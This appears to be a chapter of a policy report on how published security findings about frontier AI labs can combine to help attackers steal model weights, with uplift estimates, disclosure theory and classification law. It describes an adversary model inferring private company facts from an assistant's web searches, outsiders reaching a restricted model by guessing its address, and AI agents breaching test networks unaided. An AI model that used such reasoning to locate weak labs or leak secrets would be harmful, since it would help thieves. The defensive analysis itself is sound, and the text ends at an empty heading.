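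This kind of search used to take days of tedious work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an AI agent that starts with little more than a person's name and employer and assembles a profile from public sources. It was more than 90% accurate, took less than ten minutes and cost under $3. In one example, someone posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference, with the personal details masked, and calls it their first paper. Another of their posts mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The city has only one university, and the conference lists its accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so the agent can find the person's name.

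Chen and colleagues studied people, whose traces differ from those of a company's security program, so nobody should expect the same accuracy for labs. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the situation of labs, because its secrets belong to companies. In this experiment, AI research assistants worked on 1,001 tasks, most of which required both a company's private documents and the public web. A second AI, acting as the adversary, saw only the assistant's web searches. For one small assistant model, the adversary recovered at least part of a private fact in 34% of test runs, even though many of the searches looked harmless on their own.

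The result also depended on which model played the adversary. On the same 100 test tasks, one model found leaks in 38% of runs and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.7, in 52%. Each model also marked its own side's guesses, so part of the difference may come from more generous marking. The test also favours the adversary because it sees every search in order and the researchers designed the tasks to provoke leaks. Still, a published statement stays public while AI models improve, so an office that checks its draft against what a human analyst could piece together in an afternoon is using the wrong test. Even a check against today's models may soon be out of date.

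### Counting bits

Information theory gives a rough way to compare the formats. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twelve yes-or-no statements can therefore carry at most 12 bits on average, enough to pick out one history from 4,096.

A real series carries less, because a lab that met the level in March will probably still meet it in June. If its status has a 0.1 chance of changing in each quarter, every statement after the first carries, on average,

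−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The three-year series then carries about 1 + 11 × 0.47 ≈ 6.2 bits on average. A statement that confirms last quarter's result carries about 0.15 bits, while one that reverses it carries about 3.3. A lab whose status never changes therefore reveals less than 3 bits in three years, while other labs reveal most of their information in the few quarters when their status changes.

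One detailed release can reveal much more than a series of plain results. If the office instead published a report card for one lab, with twenty controls graded on four levels, each grade could carry up to 2 bits. The whole release could then carry up to 40 bits, enough to distinguish between more than a trillion possible report cards. Real grades would carry somewhat less, since a lab that is good at one control is usually good at others. But even 20 bits would be about three times as much as twelve quarters of plain results.

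A limit in bits is not enough, because bits measure how much a reader's uncertainty shrinks, and harm depends on what the reader was uncertain about. A single bit that settles which of two sites to attack may help an attacker far more than forty bits about controls that every lab has already described, which may not help at all.

In the table for lab D, the chance that D had met the level was 60% before any announcement, and a reader's uncertainty about it was 0.97 bits. After A's announcement, the chance fell to 50% and the uncertainty rose to 1 bit. Measured in bits, the reader knew slightly less about D, but D looked weaker, which is what an attacker choosing a target cares about.

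Database researchers had already found difficulties with the measure. Ashby and colleagues describe a formula by Denning and Morgenstern that expresses inference as the share of uncertainty about a hidden fact that the visible facts remove, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The formula usefully treats inference as a matter of degree, but Denning and Morgenstern pointed out that the remaining uncertainty is difficult or impossible to calculate in practice, and that the formula ignores the effort an inference takes. For example, an encrypted message nearly always determines the original in theory, because a reader could try every key, but nobody has time to do that in practice.

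The number of statements is no better a measure of harm. Gurung and colleagues trained their small model to protect private facts while it worked. After training, it made more web searches per task, 5.1 instead of 3.8, but the share of runs with a leak fell from 34% to 6.5%. The searches were worded differently, with only 17% naming the company, down from 43%, and far fewer containing a percentage, so the adversary had less to link.

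### Why noise does not help with five labs

In one field, differential privacy, people can add up the losses from many releases and prove that the total stays below a limit. The method is to add random noise to statistics about people before publishing them. A release is ε-differentially private if, for any two versions of a data set that differ in one person's record, no possible output is more than e^ε times as likely under one version as under the other. When ε is small, a reader can hardly tell which version produced the output, and so learns almost nothing about that person.

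The basic composition rule is that the losses add up. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves it in a few lines. The probabilities of independent releases multiply, so the ratios between the two versions multiply as well, and the exponents add:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

A publisher can therefore treat privacy as a budget and use part of it on each release. A reader who gets many answers to the same question, each with fresh noise, can average them and recover the true answer, so each answer needs more noise when there are more answers. If a publisher releases k counts on a total budget of ε, and one person can change each count by at most 1, Steinke's standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × k/ε to every count.

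For the office with twelve quarterly totals and a budget of ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 17. An insurer that reports 417 claimants can tolerate a typical error of that size, but it makes a total that can only lie between zero and five meaningless. Even if the office used the whole budget on one quarter, the standard deviation would be 1.4, enough to turn three labs into two or four. Looser versions of differential privacy, which allow a tiny chance of a larger privacy loss, handle long series better, but five labs would still be a small group, and small groups have two problems. Gary Howarth of NIST, the US standards institute, noted in 2025 that they tend to stand out and so may need more noise, and slides for NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* add that noise affects them more.

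Differential privacy also conflicts with the purpose of an attestation. It lets researchers learn about a population while hiding what is true of any one member, but an attestation about C exists to tell the public something true about C. If the office added noise to its attestations, some of its signed statements would be false, and customers and regulators would rely on them. Designers of secure databases have tried a similar idea, the cover story, which shows a user without clearance a false or sanitised record. *Inference and Cover Stories* warns that one wrong detail can make a user doubt the rest of the record and try to infer the answer some other way. If a lab assessor were caught in one false statement, readers would presumably doubt its true statements too and try to infer the answers themselves.

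So a publisher of exact findings can keep count of earlier releases, but counting them does not guarantee protection. Ganta and colleagues showed that differentially private releases stay protected even when a reader combines them with other publishers' data, so each publisher can work separately. The combined effect of exact statements has no such limit. Yesterday's 416 and today's 417 together revealed everything about the new employee, though each alone revealed almost nothing, so adding up the small separate losses would have given no warning. The office has to check what its draft reveals when combined with the entries in the inventory, including those about labs that the draft does not name.

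## Judging how much the combination helps an attacker

After finding a possible inference in a draft, a publisher still has to judge the draft's marginal uplift, which is how much its release would raise an attacker's chance of success above what other sources already give. An alarming fact adds no uplift if the attacker has already read it in a newspaper. The September report on Larkfield shows that even a dull fact can add a great deal by completing an inference.

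### Putting numbers on it

The basic calculation has three factors:

added expected loss = chance of an attempt × rise in chance of success × loss

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a capable thief tries to steal Larkfield's weights, and a 5% chance that such an attempt succeeds. If a hint in a new report raises the chance of success to 5.5%, the yearly risk of theft rises from 1% to 1.1%. If a theft cost $200 million, about what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra, the hint would add $200,000 a year in expected losses. The harm to the public could be far larger than the training bill, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

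But publicity might also push Larkfield to improve its defences. If better defences cut the chance of success by one percentage point, the yearly risk falls by 0.2 percentage points, twice what the hint added. The publisher can see which effect is larger without knowing how bad a theft would be, because the loss multiplies both.

This favorable result is fragile. If there is an even chance that Larkfield responds, the expected benefit halves and the two effects cancel. The thief can also use the hint on the day of publication, while Larkfield needs time to make repairs. If the repairs take six months, the first year breaks even, and if they take longer, the first year is worse than it would have been with silence. The publisher should also count only the improvements that a private warning would not have produced. If Larkfield would have fixed the problem after a phone call, publishing the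 hint adds risk without improving security.

So far the chance of an attempt has stayed at 20%, but a statement can change that too. If the report makes Larkfield look like an easy target and the chance of an attempt rises to 25%, the yearly risk goes from 1% to about 1.4%, mostly because of the extra attempts rather than the hint. If the report makes Larkfield look like a hard target and the chance falls to 15%, the risk drops to about 0.8%, even though the hint would still help anyone who tries.

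A publisher can also raise the risk at a lab that its draft never mentions. Suppose a thief makes one attempt a year and would accept the weights of any of the five labs, A to E. The attempt would have a 4% chance of success at A, B, C or E and a 9% chance at D. If the thief picks a lab at random, the chance of success is 5%. Working out that D is the weakest raises it to 9%, even if the thief has learned nothing about how to break in. In this example, knowing which lab to attack adds four percentage points, far more than the half point added by the hint about Larkfield.

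All these figures are invented, and no public record of attempted weight thefts is long enough to replace them with real ones. They are still useful for comparing two drafts under the same assumptions and for finding which assumption the decision depends on. Writing them down also gives critics something specific to dispute, which helps if a judge has to decide, as in the freedom-of-information case *Long v. ICE*, where experts testified.

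### When disclosure helps the defence

Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy adviser, tried to work out when each slogan is right. He distinguished four cases, based on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

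| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

A remark that a lab restricts access to its weights belongs in the public domain box, since everybody already assumes it. A proposed encryption method belongs under open source, because outside experts can find its flaws and improve it. A newly found flaw in software that several labs use belongs under information sharing, because the labs need a warning but the warning would also help thieves. The location of an unrepaired gap at one lab is closest to the military case, because the people who can repair it probably know about it already, or an assessor can tell them directly.

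Swire explains the clash of slogans mainly by how often attackers can repeat an attack. A hidden trick works best against a first attack. If attackers can easily probe a defence many times and learn something each time, they will soon know whatever the defender was hiding. Secrecy therefore does little to protect firewalls, mass-market software and encryption, which attackers can probe in this way. A lab uses many ordinary products that anyone can buy and practise on, but it arranges them in a way that exists nowhere else. Swire's reasoning supports being open about the products and more cautious about the arrangement.

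He concludes that disclosure mostly helps attackers when defenders can reliably identify their own people and have a chain of command that can order repairs. It helps defenders more when there are many outside users, the friendly ones can't be reached separately, and nobody can order them all to act. A frontier lab looks like the first situation, since it has a security team that takes instructions from management.

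Unlike an army, which usually wants to close a gap in its own lines, a company may not want to pay for the repair. Swire's article also covers defenders' incentives and the role of disclosure in accountability, and these seem to matter more for weights than the technical help outsiders can give. A lab's engineers learn nothing from a public statement that the lab missed its promised security level, but the statement may still improve the defence because customers and regulators will ask about it.

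A later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes two easily confused motives for secrecy, protecting security and gaining a competitive advantage. Only the first belongs in an estimate of uplift. If a lab objects to a sentence because a rival would learn from it, the objection may have merit, but the publisher should not count it as help to an attacker.

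The security researcher Aitel (2004) attacked Swire's conclusion that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security, asking, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" People notice when a chair is stolen, but a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. A lab might therefore never find out that a published statement helped an attacker, and the absence of known thefts since its last report is weak evidence that the report was harmless. This weakens the hope of filling in Swire's four boxes from experience more than it weakens the boxes themselves. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) pointed out that the model ranks its factors as high or low, without numbers.

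### What the FBI learned and did not publish

The FBI's Operation Mosaic tested the mosaic effect on the bureau's own records. William Webster, then the FBI's director, described the test in a 1982 article, which the D.C. Circuit quoted in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019). He explained how harmless-looking records released under FOIA could reveal sources or investigations when a requester combined them with other releases or with personal knowledge.

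Outsiders cannot learn much from the FBI's test, although it sounds like the ideal experiment. In *Operation Mosaic*, a FOIA request to the FBI, Gradecki (2016) wrote that the agency had used documents it had already released, and that no details or results had ever become public. The FBI replied that it had no responsive documents. Another requester, Ryan Shapiro, sued the agency. A search for the test's name had found five files. Two concerned a human trafficking operation in which "Mosaic" was part of a business's name. The FBI described the other three only as counterintelligence and organised crime information and said that they weren't relevant. Webster had said that the effect was perhaps greatest in those two fields, so the judges wanted a fuller explanation and sent the case back.

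Without the results, outsiders can't tell how many documents the testers used, how much the testers already knew, or how many combinations failed. Estimating uplift requires data on the failures as well as the successes.

Webster's earlier testimony to Congress is more informative. He gave it at a hearing in February 1979, published as the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Freedom of Information Act* (1981). Prisoners were then making about 16% of FOIA requests to the FBI, up from 6% fifteen months earlier, and Webster believed that many wanted to identify the informants who had put them in prison. He said that requesters were pooling what they received, and that one organised crime group had made a concerted effort. He also said, apparently out of habit, that he knew of no informant who had been physically harmed as a result.

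In terms of the formula, Webster had good evidence of attempts and almost none of success. He was not a neutral witness, and he sent Congress proposals to amend the Act later that year. But two of his points also apply to AI labs. The first is that an employee who decides what to release cannot know what the requester already knows. The second is that people, including a federal judge, had stopped talking to the FBI because they feared disclosure. A lab's engineers might likewise become less frank with an auditor whose reports they distrust, and the formula doesn't account for this.

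### How much public information turned out to matter

The best count of facts useful to an attacker comes from *Mapping the Risks*, a 2004 RAND study of whether geographic information would help someone attack a dam, a power plant or another important site in the United States. US agencies had removed a good deal of such information from their websites after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs or offices that offered geographic information to the public. From these they picked 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain something sensitive. Specialists in attack planning then rated how useful each would be to an attacker, and the team looked for other sources of the same information.

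| Stage of the screening | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked potentially relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful once attack specialists had rated them | 36 | 5.7% |
| Useful and also hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

RAND's experts on geographic data made the first estimate, 78%, without consulting the attack specialists, and the figure later fell to 6%. People who know a subject well can see that a fact is relevant, but they may not know whether an attacker would need it. An auditor's draft should therefore go to at least one reader who understands how thieves work.

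The number fell from 36 to four, by contrast, because the same information was available elsewhere. For one offshore oil platform, the team found nautical charts, county maps, a diving magazine and a television episode set on the platform. Ships need to know where the platform is, so hiding the government's map would achieve little. The four remaining datasets were already offline or behind passwords. Agencies had withdrawn another 35 that the team rated low in significance or lower, which suggests some of the removals after the attacks had deprived the public of information for little or no gain in security.

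The study is reassuring about single sources, but it doesn't cover the mosaic effect. RAND explicitly left out sensitive information that might arise from combining data from different sources, because of its instructions and a lack of time. This omission may matter, because about 40% of the datasets with low or medium significance were tools that combined several kinds of information and let users compare sites, though RAND thought an attacker could reproduce most of them with simple analysis.

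The ratings were also expert judgements that nobody tested with an actual attack, and the sample was not random. A terrorist who lacks information about one target can choose another, but someone who wants to steal the best AI model has only a few targets. A missing fact might therefore hold up a weight thief more than it would a terrorist.

RAND found that information for choosing and locating a target was generally plentiful, while current, detailed information for planning an attack was scarce. The main targets that were hard to identify were hidden choke points, such as a part of a power grid that much else depends on in ways that aren't obvious. A publisher can follow RAND in asking first whether the information would help an attacker, then whether the attacker could get it elsewhere, and finally, if it is both useful and hard to get, whether the benefits of publishing outweigh the danger.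 For a mosaic, the publisher has to ask the first two questions about what an attacker could infer by combining a sentence with other sources, as well as about the sentence itself. Nobody would learn much from the September report on Larkfield alone, but a thief could not reach the same conclusion about the second site without it.

### Substitutes and missing pieces

A much older experiment seems at first to contradict RAND. In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to see whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. It gave the task to physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, who relied on the open literature. When they needed an experimental result, they described the experiment in writing and the laboratory told them what would have happened. After about three person-years of work, they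 had a design that the laboratory considered credible. The public version of the report has long passages blacked out.

The public literature as a whole gave these physicists most of what they needed, while RAND found that hardly any single public source mattered. Both can be true because if any one textbook had been unavailable, the physicists could have found the same material in another. When many sources can replace each other, the whole collection is dangerous, but each item adds almost no uplift, so withholding one more does almost nothing.

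In the Larkfield case, by contrast, a thief needs all three documents, so nearly all the risk came from publishing the last one, the September report. The office that wrote it was the only one of the three sources that could still choose not to publish, even though the company and the auditor had contributed just as much information.

The experiment's result also deserves somewhat less weight because the physicists had time, training and a helpful laboratory, and they only had to produce a design on paper. A country that wanted a weapon would still have needed the nuclear material. Likewise, knowing which of Larkfield's sites is weaker doesn't get a thief through that site's defences.

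### The Mythos access

The clearest recent case of combination at an AI lab happened on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own systems first. A small group of outsiders gained access to the model the same day.

The group met in a private online chat devoted to unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had working credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting. The group still had to find the model, so it used details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s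 AI model Mythos*, describes these details as leaked knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, from which the group guessed the location. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the guess to familiarity with how Anthropic named the addresses of its other models.

The group kept using the model and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks so that nobody would notice. Bloomberg published the story on April 21, two weeks after the launch. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication of activity beyond the contractor's environment or any effect on its own systems.

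This shows that combining pieces of information can work against a leading lab, and quickly. Companies adopt naming habits so that people can find things, and knowing one is almost harmless by itself. This one became valuable to somebody who had a working login and wanted to find something new.

But the case is weaker evidence about published security findings than it looks. The naming habits came at least partly from stolen material, and no auditor would publish a credential like the one used. No report says anyone took the weights. Running a model through somebody else's account is much less serious than copying it, because the lab can close the account. How much the naming habits helped is also unclear. Someone with the credential might have found the model anyway after more guesses, in which case the breach saved some time and perhaps avoided some attention. David Lindner, a security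 executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies and a leak was almost bound to happen.

An official statement may also have given the group a reason to try to get in, without helping it do so. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was "effectively a challenge" to people outside the program. If he is right, the announcement raised the chance of an attempt, an effect that a publisher who looks only for technical hints will miss.

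### When reading everything costs almost nothing

AI agents can now link scattered facts at almost no cost, a task that once required a person to read everything. A lab's security program is harder to profile than the people Chen and colleagues' agent profiled. But even if profiling it cost a hundred times as much, the total would be under $300, a small part of an SL2 attacker's $10,000 budget.

AI agents have also become better at attacking without any hints. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK government's AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1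 that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

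At the median price, an SL2 attacker's whole budget would pay for 59 runs.

This result can be read in two opposite ways. On one reading, if a model can find its own way into a hardened network for $168, an attacker hardly needs hints, and publishers can relax a little. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of hacking ability partly as carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Swire's argument about repetition also supports this reading, since repeated low-cost probes gradually reveal what a defender keeps secret. On the other reading, the same kind of agent can read every statement a lab has ever made, so hints that used to go unnoticed will now reach attackers who can use them.

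A little algebra shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a set of public statements, read together, reveals a weakness. Let c be the chance that an attacker puts the statements together, p the chance that the attacker would have found the weakness anyway, and k the chance that an attacker who knows the weakness succeeds. If the first two are independent, then

uplift = c × (1 − p) × k

Suppose that when people read the statements manually, c and p were both 10% and k was 20%. The statements then added 1.8 percentage points to the chance of success. Suppose AI raises c to 90% and leaves k unchanged. If attackers now find half of such weaknesses unaided (p = 50%), the uplift is 9 points, five times the original amount. If they find 95% unaided, it is 0.9 points, half the original amount. With these numbers, AI makes the statements more dangerous unless it also lets attackers find at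 least 90% of such weaknesses without them.

On Zero Energy, the newest models may be past that point. But twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% at 95% confidence. The conditions also favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards were switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on tests with real software and hardware, the older of the two successful models solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top category, "Elite".

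The absence of defenders is especially important when judging hints. A published hint helps an attacker more against a well-watched lab than against a test network with no defenders, because reading the lab's reports alerts nobody and replaces probes that somebody might notice. Some facts, such as the date on which a lab expects to finish a repair, are also hard to discover by probing.

For now, the second reading seems safer for people who publish findings about frontier labs. It could be wrong, and a tester could check this fairly directly by running the same model against the same network with and without a file of typical public statements, then comparing the success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a good subject because it never got into Zero Energy, so any success with the file would be due to the hints. Even if the first reading is right, labs have little reason to feel safe, because at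 p = 95%, attackers in the example succeed 19% of the time without any hints, compared with 2% in the days of manual reading.

Real-world observations from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) fit the idea that attackers now make better use of what is already known. The agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, with lower costs for the attackers, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The NCSC's head said in early November that AI was also helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Faster repairs shorten the time a hint stays useful, which strengthens the case for publishing. But another NCSC official warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers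 can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

Restrictions on the strongest models delay attackers, though perhaps not by much. The AI Security Institute found earlier in 2026 that models with downloadable weights trailed the strongest models in hacking ability by less than in 2025, when the gap was six to ten months. It cautioned that this finding did not show whether they would match the latest jumps in ability.

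Any estimate of uplift also goes out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks a model can reliably complete, measured in human expert time, was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. An auditor who reports annually therefore cannot reuse last year's judgement about what an attacker could work out, but can use the same AI tools to help screen the new draft.

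### Which statements help most

Nobody has measured how much different kinds of security finding help an attacker, so any ranking is a judgement. This one runs from least to most helpful, on the assumption that nothing else about the lab is public.

| Type of statement | Larkfield example | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A general level met | Larkfield met SL3 on June 1 | A rough idea of which attacks would probably fail |
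| A weakness repaired and retested | Assessors found a fault in access control, and it is now closed | Some insight into the lab's past mistakes |
| A total for a few unnamed labs | Three of five labs met SL3 | Better odds when choosing a target, especially if some of the labs then speak |
| A named lab below a level | Larkfield did not meet SL3 | A target |
| A named lab's gap, with dates | Larkfield will meet SL3 by the end of December | A target and a deadline |
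| A kind of weakness, still open | Larkfield's checks on suppliers are inadequate | A promising method |
| An open weakness and its location | The fault is at the second site | A plan |

The upper rows help mainly with choosing a target, and the lower rows help mainly with planning an attack, the kind of information RAND found scarce. The middle rows are more worrying here than they would have been in RAND's study, because anyone can find a dam on a map and see roughly how important it is, but outsiders know very little about which AI lab guards its weights worst. Knowing which lab that is can by itself nearly double a thief's chances, as the example of lab D showed.

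Combining statements also moves them down the table. By itself, the September report on Larkfield belongs in the fifth row because it gives a gap and a date. Combined with the other two documents, it also gives a location, which brings it close to the last row even though it doesn't describe any fault.

Once somebody has closed a weakness and tested the repair, the finding moves up from the last row to the second, and the argument for publishing it becomes much stronger. A promise to repair is not enough, since it leaves the weakness open and adds a deadline. Even after a repair, an attacker can learn something from the finding about how a lab tends to work, just as Anthropic's old naming habits helped outsiders find a new model.

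## Deciding whether a compilation may be classified

A private auditor who thinks a combination of facts is too dangerous to publish can leave it out. A government office also has to plan for FOIA requests, and its strongest ground for refusing one is that the information is properly classified. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), usually called Executive Order 13526, sets the rules on what officials may classify.

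An assessor should first check that the 2009 order is still in force, because the government has been considering changes. When President Trump told agencies to review their classification policies, the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New executive order gives DOGE more control of agency records* suggested that the results might inform a new order. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), dated May 28, described structural reform as still under evaluation. In July 2026, the binding rules for agencies, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), were still based on that order. As of early December, no order appears to have replaced or amended the 2009 order.

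### The two-part test

Section 1.7(e) of the order covers compilations. An official may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that

1. meets the order's standards for classification, and
2. is not otherwise revealed in the individual items.

The first part applies the four conditions for classifying any information. An official with the proper authority must make the decision. The government must own, produce, commission or control the information. The subject must be on the order's list, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

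Two items on the list could cover weight security: technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security. It is now easier to argue that a private company's defences relate to national security, because a June 2026 presidential memo directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

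Officials don't have to describe the damage in writing when they classify something, but under the Code of Federal Regulations they must be able to do so if somebody challenges the decision. Saying only that the facts could combine would not be enough. An estimate of marginal uplift comes much closer, so it makes sense to write one when they classify the compilation.

### Three documents about the five labs

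Suppose the office that assesses labs A to E holds three documents, each made up entirely of unclassified items.

| Document | What the items reveal together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A file joining two internal lists | D is below SL3 until March | Passes |
| A table of B's published results | B fell below SL3 in the seventh quarter and was back in the ninth | Fails |
| A memo setting the published total beside the announcements by A, B and C | D and E did not meet SL3 | Arguable |

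One internal list gives results and repair dates by code number, and shows that lab 4 is below SL3 until March. The other, which the accounts staff use for travel claims, shows that lab 4 is D. Neither list alone connects D with a gap, but the joined file does. The office can also describe the damage, because a foreign intelligence service could concentrate on D before March.

The table about B fails because the office's ninth statement already reported that B met SL3 again after falling below it in the seventh quarter. That one item reveals everything the table does. The history may well be sensitive, but the office should have considered that before publishing the ninth statement. The order makes it difficult to take information back. Even information that an agency has declassified and released can be reclassified only if the agency head approves in writing and the agency can recover the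 information without drawing attention to it, which is close to impossible with a web page.

No single item in the memo reveals that D and E missed the level, so the memo seems to meet the second part of the test. But anyone can do the subtraction, and it is hard to say what damage the memo would add. An official who wanted to classify it could argue that outsiders can't be sure all four statements refer to the same quarter, and that the memo would remove their doubt. The strength of this argument depends on how much doubt they had. Under the order, an official with significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified. But this rule creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, so it depends largely on the official's restraint.

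An employee who puts together a compilation may classify it by applying existing guidance, but if it reveals something new, they must refer it to an original classification authority, an official with the power to make new classification decisions. Guidance on the security of private AI labs is probably scarce, so most early cases will have to go to one of these officials. A government contractor who writes something that may need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide.

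Passing the test doesn't make the whole report classified. When the classified part is small, the order directs officials to put it in a classified addendum whenever practicable. They must also set a date or event for declassification. For D, a successful retest of the repair would make more sense than the default of ten years.

### Quist's objection

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, thought that officials should rarely need to classify compilations. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), he proposed that a collection should be unclassified if every component, including its context, is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. An adversary who can get the items can combine them without help. Classifying the collection then costs money without protecting anything, and people who see classification markings on information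 anyone could assemble stop taking the markings seriously.

The remedy follows from what Quist calls the keystone principle. If somebody cuts a secret photograph into puzzle pieces, at least one piece must also be secret, or an adversary could reassemble the picture. For the joined file about D, the obvious keystone is the list that matches code numbers to labs. If the office classified only the joined file, a requester could still ask for the two lists separately. If it classifies the keystone, it can let the other list circulate.

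The Defense Department published indexes of unclassified report titles for several years, then began classifying the indexes because they seemed to reveal trends in military research. Quist argued that if the trends were secret, the titles that revealed them should have been secret too.

Quist also argued that an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so a compilation of them does none either, just as any number of zeros adds up to zero. Taken literally, this rules out the mosaic effect. But he also wanted officials to judge each item as if its reader were an expert who already knew everything released on the subject. By that standard, the September report on Larkfield was never harmless, and an official who treated it as harmless made a mistake. This is the same test as marginal uplift, and it is a much stronger argument than the sum of zeros.

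The remedy works less well when no single piece is the key. In a later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist describes a hypothetical case where the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. Nobody had settled whether a list of 23 silos, or of 498, would be secret. Some real guidance made a list secret once it was "substantially complete", without specifying whether that meant 75% or 99%. Quist points out that an employee who chose a figure would be making a decision reserved for an original classification authority. He also quotes a 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin with a better solution for records that add up to a secret total, which was to classify enough of them that the rest could not reveal it.

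### What a compiler can add

Quist accepted that a compiler sometimes adds information, and the case for classifying compilations depends largely on this. For example, an expert may pick out the few reliable or important items from a large collection. Dozens of public documents mention a lab's security, and a government memo identifying the four worth reading would give an attacker information that the documents themselves do not contain.

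Completeness can be informative too. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Quist quotes, treated compilations of unclassified items as generally unclassified, but allowed officials to classify the fact that a compilation was complete for its purpose. A thief who has found three security gaps at a lab doesn't know whether there is a fourth, but could find out from an official list marked as complete.

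The same guidance allowed officials to classify the fact that a compilation represented an official evaluation. Readers may suspect from a supplier's late delivery that C is below SL3, but they could be wrong. If the office states that C is below SL3, readers can rely on it because its staff have been inside C.

Quist saw no reason to classify a compilation merely because it took a long time to assemble, if clerks could do the work without expertise. Effort is an even weaker reason now that AI agents do this kind of work for a few dollars.

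Quist's position is closer to the order's than it first seems. He did not object to classifying an association between facts, which he treated as a separate subject, and Section 1.7(e) requires an "additional association or relationship". The joined file about D would probably qualify under both. The two positions are more likely to differ on the memo, where every item is public and the office adds little except its authority. An assessor would do well to start with Quist's remedy, which is to look for one item to protect. Classifying the compilation makes more sense when there is no such item, or when the office has added knowledge of its own.

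### The Navy's guidance

On July 21, 2008, the US Navy's Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions on classification guides, which staff use to decide what to classify. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each instruction included a direction to consider classification by compilation when updating the guides, because the Navy had so much data on its networks and websites. An earlier executive order was in force then, but its test for compilations had the same wording. The Federation warned that the policy lends itself to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

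The Navy's approach has some merit because an authorised official considers likely combinations in advance, so a junior employee doesn't have to improvise. But while a large volume of data is a reason to look for compilations, the test still requires an official to find a particular association in the data and describe the damage that disclosing it would do.

A classification guide also has to be specific to be useful, and many aren't. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the research agency DARPA. Eight were deficient in some way, and three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the user.

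Staff can apply a vague entry in a classification guide many times. Agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017 and 49 million decisions that applied existing ones, more than 800 for each original, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The figures are rough because the agencies kept poor records. For AI labs, a usable entry would be "the name of a lab together with an unmet security level and a repair date." An entry such as "Sensitive compilations about AI security" would leave users to decide which compilations are sensitive.

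### Hiding mistakes

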